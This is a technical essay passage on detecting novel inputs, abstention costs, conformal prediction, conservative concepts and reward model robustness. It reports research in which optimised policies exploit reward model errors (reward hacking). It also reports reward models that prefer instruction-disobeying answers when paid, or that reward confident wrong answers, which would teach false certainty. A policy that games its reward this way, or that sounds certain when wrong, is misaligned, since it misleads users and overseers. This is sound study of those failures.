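The 655 novel photographs became the benchmark. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that the original labellers had called an electric ray. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on each of eight image classifiers, and the best combination had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. Using the best detector for each set, one classifier had an FPR@95 of 65.0% on these photographs, 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 1.2% on a set of plant photographs. An operator could not choose the best detector without examples of the novel inputs. These photographs are harder than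 most because ImageNet's original labellers had mistaken every one of them for a known category.

Vision-language models, which compare a picture with written category names, allow another kind of score. The designer adds negative labels, names of things outside the known categories, and calculates

s = K / (K + N)

where K is the sum of exp(100 × similarity) over the known names and N is the same sum over the negative ones. Suppose the photograph of the barb has a similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray" and 0.32 to "Denison barb", and every other name is much further away. Then s is 0.12 and the detector flags the picture. If nobody thought to include "Denison barb", s is close to 1 and the detector accepts it.

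Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet category and used them as negative labels. With these labels, the best vision-language model had an FPR@95 of 51.3%, compared with 71.8% for the best score without negative labels. When they supplied the correct names of the novel things, the FPR@95 fell to 6.0%. The model's features therefore contained nearly all the information needed, but it lacked a list of the things that might appear. The extra class for keyboards and porcupines failed for the same reason.

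Detection is much easier when the novel inputs are very different from the familiar ones. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports FPR@95 figures below 2% for a model that separates photographs of food from unrelated pictures. Which detection score works best also depends on the test set. In *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on textures, with an FPR@95 of 39% against 50%, but on another of the six test sets it accepted 93% of the OOD images, compared with 20% for MSP.

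Results for language models are similarly uneven. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested a small model (160 million parameters) on five kinds of text that differ from its training data. Perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text a low likelihood, had an average AUROC of 0.78 and an FPR@95 of 59%. On one of the five, a set of reports, its AUROC was 0.48. The paper's method raised the average AUROC to 0.87 but lowered the FPR@95 only to 56%. On posts from the forum 4chan, it had an AUROC of 0.88 but still accepted 88% of the posts at the usual threshold. A method can therefore have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold an operator would use.

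Comparing such figures also requires checking which class counts as positive. *Trust The Typical* (2026) flags harmful prompts by their distance from a collection of safe ones. Its FPR@95 is the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, whereas the figures above give the share of novel inputs that a detector misses.

### Why most flags can be false

None of these percentages tells an operator how many flags will be correct, because that also depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 100 of them are novel. The detector has an FPR@95 of 60%, slightly better than the MSP average of Li and colleagues, and uses the corresponding threshold:

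| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 535 flags (7.5%) are correct. At 30 seconds per flag, a person needs about four and a half hours to find those 40 novel inputs, and another 60 are never flagged.

A better detector cannot solve this at the same threshold. Even if it caught all 100 novel inputs, it would raise 495 false alarms, so 17% of its flags would be correct. The operator can accept 99% of familiar inputs instead of 95%, which cuts the false alarms to 99 but also lets more novel inputs through. If the detector then caught 20 of the 100 novel inputs, 17% of its flags would be correct.

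The same detector is more useful where novel inputs are common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were novel, it would catch 400 and raise 450 false alarms, so 47% of its flags would be correct. An operator should therefore estimate the rate of novel inputs before buying a detector, for example by having someone inspect a few hundred random inputs from where the classifier will run.

### The cost of an error and the cost of abstaining

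A system can be worth using even if most of its flags are false, because withholding an answer may be cheap. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs E, and abstention costs A, for instance the price of having a person label the input. If the classifier is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E. Answering is cheaper than abstaining when

(1 − p) × E < A, that is, when p > 1 − A/E

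If an error costs £10 and having a person label the input costs £1, the classifier should answer when its chance of being right is above 90%. If an error costs £100, the threshold rises to 99%. If a label costs as much as an error, abstaining is never worthwhile.

One kind of error is often worse than another. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a missed pneumothorax, 5 to a false alarm, and 2 to a referral to a radiologist. If q is the probability that a scan shows a pneumothorax, the expected loss is 100q for answering "no" and 5 × (1 − q) for answering "yes". "No" has a lower expected loss than a referral when q is below 2%, and "yes" does when q is above 60%. The system should refer everything in between. It would refer a scan with a 3% chance of pneumothorax, even though "no" would be right 97% of the time.

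These thresholds are correct only if the probabilities are accurate. The cow–camel classifier gives the cow on sand a 95% probability of being a camel, so it would answer wrongly under a 90% threshold. Developers can use labelled ID examples to correct the probabilities, so that answers with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, but this does not make the probabilities correct for cows on sand. Kang and colleagues' design, in which the network predicts a reward for abstaining, protects only against inputs whose features fade towards the training average.

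The operator can use a separate novelty flag as further evidence about p. Suppose that, for the 10,000 inputs above, the classifier is wrong on every novel input and on 5% of familiar ones, whether flagged or not. It is then wrong on 12.1% of flagged inputs, so at £10 per error, answering one costs £1.21 on average, more than the £1 for a person's label. It is wrong on 5.6% of unflagged inputs, so answering one of those costs £0.56 on average. The system should therefore abstain on flagged inputs, even though 92.5% of the flags are false. This reduces the total cost only slightly, from £5,950 to about £5,840. If the classifier were wrong on only 1% of familiar inputs, abstaining on every flagged input would increase the total cost from £1,990 to about £2,080.

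The calculation changes if the classifier would have misclassified many of the false alarms. MSP flags familiar inputs whose labels are uncertain, and a classifier is more likely to be wrong about these. Suppose it is wrong on 30% of the familiar inputs that MSP flags, and still on 5% of familiar inputs overall. Abstaining on the flagged inputs then reduces the total cost from £5,950 to £4,600. Li and colleagues are right that MSP does not distinguish uncertain labels from novelty, but flagging both may help an operator who wants to avoid errors. It does not help someone who needs to know whether a new species has arrived.

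Language models can also abstain in words, by saying that a question has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details and unknown answers. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current ones. Many unanswerable questions look ordinary. "How long will the journey take?" has no answer unless the user has named a destination, but a novelty score would be unlikely to flag it because it resembles thousands of answerable questions.

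*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If that holds for current models, developers may be able to improve abstention by training models to use this internal distinction when deciding whether to answer.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. In a common version, the developer sets aside some labelled examples, say 99, that played no part in training. The program scores each example as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, then sorts the scores. If the 95th smallest score is 0.90, the program outputs every label that scores 0.90 or less on a new input, which means every label with a probability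 of at least 10%.

| Picture | Probability of "cow" | Probability of "camel" | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 99.3% | 0.7% | cow |
| Blurred animal on grass | 60% | 40% | cow, camel |
| Cow on sand | 5% | 95% | camel |
| Aeroplane over grass | 98% | 2% | cow |

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new example and the 99 old ones would be equally likely to arrive in any order. The correct label's score for the new example is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, so the set contains the correct label with at least that probability. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but the sets will be larger.

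If all 99 calibration pictures show cows on grass or camels on sand, a cow on sand breaks the assumption. The correct label's score is 0.95 for every such cow, above the cut-off, so the set never contains "cow". If one input in ten is a cow on sand and the rest are exchangeable with the calibration pictures, the set contains the correct label about 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% of the time. Users can't detect the shortfall from the output, because the sets for cows on sand look as certain as the rest. The problem is worse for the aeroplane, because no set of known labels can contain the correct one.

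Taylor and colleagues point out that conformal prediction detects some ambiguities, because it must usually give ambiguous inputs several labels to keep its promised accuracy. They also note that assuming exchangeability is only slightly weaker than assuming independent examples from one distribution, and that 95% accuracy is not enough where a single error could be very harmful. KWIK learning drops the assumption about future inputs, but it must assume that one of its candidate rules is correct.

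Even with exchangeable data, the 95% guarantee is an average over all inputs. If one familiar animal in twenty is a calf, and the sets are wrong for every calf but right for every adult, the guarantee still holds. An operator who needs it to hold for calves has to calibrate on them separately. For a new camera or region, collecting fresh calibration examples there restores the guarantee for as long as conditions stay the same.

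### Open-set recognition and conservative concepts

All these methods add a check to a classifier that has already divided the whole input space among its known categories. Open-set recognition instead aims to give each known category a limited region and reject whatever lies outside those regions. Rozumnyi and colleagues define the task as identifying images that belong to none of the training categories, and note that many researchers use "OOD detection" for the same thing. But the cow on sand is OOD and still belongs to a known category, so a perfect open-set classifier would accept it.

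On a square plot of the two cow–camel features, each running from −5 to 5, the linear classifier labels every point "cow" or "camel". If it accepted only points within the Mahalanobis threshold of 6.0, the two categories together would cover 19% of the square. The essay *Ambiguity Detection* proposes training a classifier to keep these regions small by adding a penalty to its loss for the share of the input space that it assigns to known categories. The essay reports no experiments, and it acknowledges that this share is difficult to measure for images, since randomly generated pictures are nearly all noise and are little help in locating the boundary.

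A small region can still be the wrong one. The 19% includes the aeroplane over grass, which is close to the cow pictures in both features, and excludes the cow on sand. Lowering the threshold far enough would exclude the aeroplane too, but it would also reject many ordinary cows.

AI safety researchers study a related idea under the name "conservative concepts". *conservative concept*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, defines the aim as a rule that is simple but accepts as few things as possible. It gives an example in which someone has labelled 3, 5, 13 and 19 as instances of an unknown category of numbers. These rules all fit:

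| Rule | Numbers accepted | Is 11 accepted? | Is 9 accepted? | Is 23 accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Unlimited | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | yes | yes | no |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | no | no | no |

The last rule is the most cautious, but it is only a list, so it doesn't generalise. The entry recommends something like the second or third. If the person was thinking of prime numbers, the third rule classifies 9 and 11 correctly but wrongly excludes 23 and every larger prime.

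The practical case is an AI system that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may not exclude poisoned burritos, because none of the five other things was one. The designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the system might then learn to avoid botulinum and still accept ricin, so they would have to think of every poison. A conservative rule stays close to the positive examples. Since none of the five burritos was poisonous, it should exclude poisoned ones without anyone listing the poisons. It must still allow some variation, because no new burrito will match the first five molecule for molecule.

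Taylor and colleagues make the same point with 10,000 examples of screwdrivers. The simplest concept that fits them might include extremely small screwdrivers, which are cheap to produce and useless, while the smallest concept would include only the 10,000 originals. They suggest defining the conservative concept as the set of things that are unambiguously positive. With the four rules that fit the cow–camel labels, a conservative classifier would accept a picture as a cow only when all four agree. This requires both a cow's shape and grass, so the classifier would reject every real cow on a beach.

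How much this matters depends on the system's purpose. A system that makes a burrito needs only one good example. It therefore loses little if all five examples used wheat tortillas and its concept excludes corn ones. A system that recognises burritos for a food inspector would wrongly reject every burrito in a corn tortilla. A filter that accepts only prompts close to known safe ones, as in *Trust The Typical*, likewise risks rejecting harmless but unusual requests. In such cases, each wrongful exclusion does as much harm as an abstention, and the operator can include it in the calculation above.

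A photograph also doesn't provide enough information in the burrito example, because a poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical. The entry therefore argues that the system must apply the conservative rule to its model of the burrito itself. It also warns that even a small region may contain a dangerous instance. A powerful system searching for the most extreme thing its concept allows could find that instance, even if an ordinary cook never would.

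Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher, questioned whether conservative concepts need separate work. Suppose the designers have a process that can identify a real burrito given enough time, and they reward the system whenever that process would approve. A system that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" could then use it to earn the reward, without a special method for producing cautious concepts. If the designers have no such process and only hope that the system will extend the examples as intended, he considered the prospects hopeless. His first case depends on a check that detects the poisons. A check based on appearance would approve the poisoned burrito, and the system would have no reason to treat it as doubtful.

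## Testing a reward model on responses unlike its training data

Christiano's first case needs a process that can determine whether a system did what its designers wanted. Chatbot developers usually use a reward model for this, because people cannot read every response during training.

A reward model sorts responses into good and bad by scoring them, though it has no named categories. Of two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score counts as good. A developer can also set a fixed cutoff and discard every answer that scores below it. The raters' comparisons settle whether a response is good or bad only if it resembles the responses they saw.

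### When better answers are also longer

Suppose raters compared pairs of answers in which the better one always made one more correct point and was also 100 words longer. A simple reward model might score each answer as

r = a × (correct points) + b × (hundreds of words)

The better answer then leads by a + b. If raters picked it 88% of the time, training sets a + b to 2, because sigmoid(2) is 0.88. The comparisons do not determine a and b separately, so all of these models fit equally well:

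| a | b | Lead of the better answer in a training pair | Lead of the better answer when it is 100 words shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

The last column is a − b. The first model still scores the better answer higher, the second scores the two equally, and the third scores the worse one higher. Gradient descent from zero would produce the second model, because the two features always change together in training. The fourth model penalises length. It ranks this new pair correctly, but it would give a lower score to an answer that needs 400 extra words to make one more correct point, since 3 − 4 is −1. Comparisons of the new kind would determine a − b, and therefore both weights.

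*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for this problem, in which a model that is learning a reward comes to depend on a spurious correlation. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that the problem gets worse when irrelevant features could serve as shortcuts, when raters' choices are noisy, and when part of the situation is hidden from the reward model. For instance, a reward model that is given a summary but not the original document cannot check the facts and can only learn what accurate summaries tend to look like.

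### New responses, new prompts and new domains

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the evidence by type of shift from the training data. The responses may come from a language model with a different style. Llama models, for example, tend to write a few structured steps, while Qwen models write longer answers. The prompts may be harder or worded differently. The domain may be new, such as history for a reward model trained on mathematics. An auditor who changes one of these at a time can find which one causes the errors.

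*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) reports that one reward model was 72.3% accurate on familiar data and 65.69% accurate on responses that the researchers had machine-translated from English. The survey wrongly describes the second figure as the accuracy after random changes to words in the responses. The researchers tested random word changes in a separate experiment and plotted those results in a chart.

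Their reward model, from the open-source OpenAssistant project, chose the better of two summaries of a text. They translated the text, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time, and averaged the results:

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
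| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so translating the responses removed about 30% of the model's lead over chance, and translating the prompts removed 9%. Translating the prompts probably did less harm because both responses answer the same prompt, so anything an unusual prompt adds to both scores cancels out. Some of the loss on translated responses may come from the test rather than the model, because machine translation can blur the difference between a good summary and a bad one.

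Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. In the experiment with random words, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident about mildly unusual responses. With heavier changes, confidence fell too and the gap nearly closed. A developer who relies on confidence to spot bad rankings would therefore catch them more easily when the responses are nonsense than when they are slightly odd. LeVine and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether the raters' original preference still holds after heavy changes.

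The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a reward model that learned to check steps in mathematics and also worked in physics and chemistry, but much less well in psychology and history. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, tested five existing reward models on Arabic comparisons and found accuracies from 75.9% to 83.2%. More training data did not guarantee higher accuracy, since a model trained on 40 million examples scored 81.3% and one trained on 70,000 scored 83.2%. The paper does not report the same models' accuracy on matching English comparisons, so the figures do not show how much the change of language reduced accuracy.

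### Small changes that separate two rules

A large change of subject can reduce a reward model's accuracy less than a small change that makes two rules that both fit the training data give different answers. For *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of datasets, training a reward model on one dataset in each pair and testing it on the other. Their main model, the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, remained accurate across many changes of subject. After training on Python programming problems, it was 84% accurate on questions about American history.

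Other pairs tested whether the reward model had learned a particular wrong rule. In one, the better answer was always shorter in training and always longer in the test. In another, the reward model was trained on ordinary instructions, then tested on prompts that offered the responder a reward, such as $100, for disobeying an instruction. It often preferred the disobedient answer. Clymer and colleagues suggest that it had learned to judge whether a response fits a kind of character common in internet text, who would take the money, rather than whether the response follows instructions.

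The researchers selected 15 of the 69 pairs as a benchmark, choosing ones on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly. The best of their training methods, which scores a response by a single direction in the model's internal features, was close to chance or worse on six of them. Because of how the pairs were chosen, these results can't be used to estimate how often reward models fail, but they are useful for comparing training methods. When the training and test data were of the same kind, ordinary fine-tuning was 94% accurate and the single-direction method 86%, yet the single-direction method generalised better. A developer who relied on accuracy on familiar data would therefore have chosen the method that generalised worse.

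The reward models' mistakes also had a pattern. A language model that has not been fine-tuned can rank two responses by perplexity, preferring the one it finds more predictable. The fine-tuned LLaMA model agreed with this ranking on 70% of the test examples but chose the correct response on only 66%, so perplexity predicted its choices better than the intended criterion did. The model may not have used perplexity as its cue, though. If it had, models should have relied on perplexity most when it had been a good guide in training, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.2). They think fine-tuning may favour whatever features were common in the pretraining text.

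Larger models generalised better across changes of subject, but on average no better across the pairs that tested whether a model had learned a particular wrong rule. The largest model in the study is three years old and small by current standards, so it is unclear whether this still holds.

### Current benchmarks and persistent biases

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder and more recent test. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model in the published results, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1% over six domains. It scored 98.4% at recognising answers that stay on the subject, but only 66.3% at judging whether answers follow precise instructions such as "Answer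 without the letter u".

Those percentages are not comparable with results on pairs. If a model's comparisons between the correct response and each of the other three were independent, 66.3% on four responses would correspond to about 87% on pairs. The low score on precise instructions is still informative because all four responses are ordinary chatbot answers, so general signs of quality help little and the model has to check the constraint itself.

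One domain tests reward models on questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Otherwise, training a policy on the scores may push it more strongly towards always answering "red" than towards answering correctly.

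A reward model can score well on a benchmark and still rely on a shortcut. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2, in *One Bias After Another*. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a padded correct one of about 477. The models had to score a correct solution above the wrong one. A model that ignored length would do equally well with either correct version.

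Length affected the scores of all five models, but not in the same direction. The oldest, the OpenAssistant model that LeVine and colleagues had used, usually scored the padded correct solution above the wrong one, but did no better than chance when the correct solution was short. Several newer models sometimes scored a wrong solution above a padded correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected, as with the fourth model in the table of weights above.

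The models were also biased against answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, every model gave a higher score to the one that expressed no doubt. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right. Removing one direction from a model's internal features reduced the biases about length, doubt and the order of answers, but it did not work well for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) or for bias towards the writing style of particular language models.

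Another remedy is to change the training pairs. Zhou and colleagues had a stronger language model correct each rejected response with as few edits as possible, so that the two responses differ only in what makes one better. In their example, the rejected answer gives L[0] as the last element of a Python list, and the corrected one gives L[-1]. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface cues mislead, a small reward model trained in the ordinary way scored 13.6%, far below chance. The full method, which also taught the model how much better one response was, raised this to 32.2%, so surface cues still misled the model in most cases.

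### Whether reasoning helps

Most of the reward models discussed so far output a number. A generative reward model outputs its judgement as text, often after some reasoning. Reasoning could plausibly help with unfamiliar responses, since a model that works through a solution would depend less on what good solutions usually look like.

The survey by Liu and colleagues collects tests in which both kinds of reward model were built on the same underlying model and used to find good answers to problems with known solutions. On four kinds of task absent from the reward models' training, the percentage of correct answers was 3 to 9 points higher with the generative version than with the other. On five familiar tests, it was 2 to 8 points higher. Because the generative version did better in both settings, these results do not show that its performance drops less on new tasks.

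Results on *RewardBench 2* are also mixed. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored higher than Skywork-Reward-V2 in mathematics (89.8% to 77.6%) but lower on precise instructions and on the overall average. These judges date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compare judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give one immediately, to find which kind is better for training a policy. They study creative writing, where no program can check the answer. They first trained a large judge, called Gold, on pairs of stories from Reddit, using readers' votes as the labels. They then trained smaller judges of both kinds on Gold's choices and used each judge to train a policy. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the winner more likely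 relative to the loser.

On fixed pairs of human stories, the reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often than the judges that answered immediately, at every size. But policies trained by the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak Gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. An earlier, less accurate version of a reasoning judge could also train a better policy than the finished version of the same judge.

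The reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. Gold answers without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the non-reasoning judges. A smaller follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive. Developers have some reason to use a reasoning judge to select answers to mathematical problems, but no reason to assume that training with one will produce a model that writes better.

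### Why optimisation makes rare novelties matter

Accuracy on pairs can be a poor guide to how a reward model performs during optimisation, because optimisation favours responses with unusually high scores. In best-of-N selection, the simplest form of optimisation, the policy generates N responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score.

Suppose the policy generates 1,000 candidates. Of these, 990 are of familiar kinds, and the reward model scores them perfectly. Their quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the highest score among them is about 3.2. The other ten are novel and all of average quality, but their scores contain normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The highest of ten draws is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest novel score is about 7.7. Choosing the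 highest-scoring candidate returns a novel response of average quality about 95% of the time.

In a test on random pairs of these candidates, the reward model's overall accuracy would be about 99%, which would not cause alarm. About 98% of the pairs contain no novel response, and the model ranks all of those correctly. But when it compares a novel response with a familiar one, it is right about 56% of the time.

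The damage depends on how many candidates there are, even if the share of novel ones stays at 1%:

| Candidates | Novel ones | Average score of the selected response | Its average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 7.7 | 0.2 |

As the search grows, the reward model's score keeps rising, while quality improves slightly and then collapses. Overoptimisation can occur without the reward model getting any worse, because a larger search finds more of its errors.

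Training a policy also makes the overrated responses more common. A standard objective is the average score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting policy. The policy that maximises it multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the total to one. With the distributions above and a β of 4, the share of novel responses rises from 1% to 2%, and average quality rises from 0 to 0.24. With a β of 2, the share is 17% and average quality is 0.42. With a β of 1, the share is 99.9% and average quality falls back to almost 0.

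Tien and colleagues found in experiments that optimising a confused reward drove the policy away from the situations in the reward model's training data. The policy earned high predicted rewards but low true ones.

The example assumes that the reward model's errors on novel responses are large and as likely to be positive as negative. If the model always underrated novel responses, selection would avoid them and lose only the good ones. The important quantity is the largest overestimate among the responses the policy can produce, and an average over test pairs is a poor measure of it.

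### Measurements of overoptimisation

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured the effect using a large, fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised policies against the smaller models. They tracked the gold reward against the KL divergence K, which measures how far the optimised policy's responses have moved from the original policy's. For best-of-N selection, K is about ln N − 1 + 1/N, which is 5.9 for 1,000 candidates. The gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of K and later declined, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise the result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

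Aouad and colleagues ask how far the number of comparisons limits the gain. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A response that appears in no comparison has only average expected quality, like the novel responses in the example. Only compared responses can therefore add to the expected gain, and M comparisons include at most 2M of them. If a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt, they prove that

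gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

If σ is 1 and pM is 1,000, the data support a gain of at most 3.9, however far the policy moves. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit only to 4.5. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), which is 7.6 when pM is 1,000, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and may exploit errors instead.

Real reward models do not treat responses as independent. They learn features that many responses share, which helps if those features are the intended ones but misleads otherwise. A curve of the formula's form still fitted the experiments well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 comparisons, and tested both best-of-N selection and a method that reweights the policy's responses.

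Experiments by Raychev and colleagues show the decline in a recent setting. They rated policies on an Elo scale, which converts wins and losses in pairwise comparisons into points. A policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge climbed to 803 points according to Gold, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, a 302-point lead means winning about 85% of comparisons. At the same step, a policy trained with the same judge model, but without its training as a judge, had 542 points. The trained judge was much more accurate on fixed pairs and had produced the better policy at its peak, but its policy was the worse of the two by step 460.

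Gold is also a reward model, and the optimised stories are unlike the Reddit stories it was trained on. Its scores matched readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but nobody measured how well they matched people's judgements of the optimised stories. Part of the decline could be Gold's error on unfamiliar text. The curves are therefore better evidence that optimisation makes the two reward models' scores diverge than of exactly when people would see quality fall. The same doubt applies to every experiment that uses a model in place of human raters.

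### What a test report should contain

A report on a reward model should first describe the comparisons the model learned from, including which language models wrote the responses, which subjects and languages they cover, and the share of pairs in which the preferred response was longer. If that share is close to 100%, the data did not separate length from quality.

The report should then give separate accuracy figures for new responses, new prompts and new domains, alongside the accuracy on matching familiar data and the score expected from guessing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%, an auditor needs about 760 familiar pairs and 760 new ones, if the two sets contain different pairs. Where a shortcut is plausible, the auditor should include pairs in which the cue favours the worse response, and test for a preference both for and against the cue. A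 test that only checks for a preference for long answers would miss the newer models that penalise them.

The report should also show how the reward model performs under optimisation, when responses are selected for high scores. The auditor can have the policy write batches of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 responses to each of 200 prompts, keep the response the reward model scores highest in each batch, and ask people to rate the 800 winners. At a minute each, the ratings take a little over 13 hours. The report should plot the ratings beside the reward model's scores at each batch size and mark where the ratings stop rising. If a model supplies the ratings instead, the report should state how often it agrees with people on the winners, because a model that agrees with people on ordinary responses may not agree with them on these.

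These results apply only to one pairing of reward model and policy. Malik and colleagues found that results can be much worse when the two descend from different base models, even if the reward model has a high benchmark score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, from 2024, reports that among the best reward models of its time, a higher score on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies after training. The test report should therefore specify the policy and how much optimisation the test covered. A developer who changes the policy or trains it for longer has to repeat the test, because the reward model will then score responses that the old test did not include.

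## Detecting reward scores that the training data does not support

Repeating a test with human raters after every change to the policy would be slow and expensive. It would be cheaper to estimate whether the reward model's training data supports each response's score. The idea is easiest to see in earlier work on robots, where a person writes the reward by hand.

### A stated reward as evidence

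*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects only grass and dirt on the way, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes to lava. Alice's reward contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that optimises it as written may drive straight in.

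Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the stated reward as evidence of the reward Alice intended, and only for the environment she had in mind. Their method, inverse reward design, assumes that a designer is more likely to state a reward if it produces behaviour she would value in the training environment. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of intended weights w:

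P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of w. φ lists the average total of each feature when the robot follows the stated reward in training, so w·φ is the value of that behaviour under w. A larger β models a more skilful designer. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·φ) over all the rewards the designer could have stated, each with its own φ. A candidate w therefore gains probability only if the robot's training behaviour scores higher under w than the alternatives do.

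The training environment contains no lava, so the total for lava is zero whichever reward Alice states. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the probabilities of its possible values stay the same as in the prior, unless the prior links lava to another feature. Alice's reward implies a weight of 0, but −10 or +10 would have produced the same behaviour in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the intended reward may come from a wider set than the rewards the designer could state, so it can include features she left out.

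The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose each step costs 1, the straight route takes five steps with one on lava, and the detour takes seven:

| Weight on lava | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −7 |
| 0 | −5 | −7 |
| +10 | +5 | −7 |
| Average | −5 | −7 |
| Worst case | −15 | −7 |

A planner that maximises the worst case takes the detour, but one that maximises the average drives through the lava, because averaging over the weights is the same as using the average weight and ignoring the uncertainty. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions another cautious approach, which compares each state's reward with that of some reference features.

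In the 2017 experiments, the robots trained on small grid maps of dirt and grass, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning entered the lava less often than robots that followed the stated reward literally. This held even when the robots had no lava feature and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square "target", and the planner then had no information showing that the square was unfamiliar.

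The method also needs at least one candidate reward that is reasonably close to the intended one, much as KWIK learning needs a correct rule in its set. If the robot received each terrain only as a colour value, for example, probably no weighted sum of those values would match what Alice wants.

### Combining the scores of an ensemble

Nobody can carry out this calculation exactly for a language model with billions of weights. Developers instead train an ensemble of reward models, often three to five, and treat each one as a candidate for the intended reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for combining the scores. The first takes their mean, the second takes the minimum, and the third takes the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Here are three responses scored by three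 reward models, with a λ of 0.1:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 6, 1, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.88 |
| C | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

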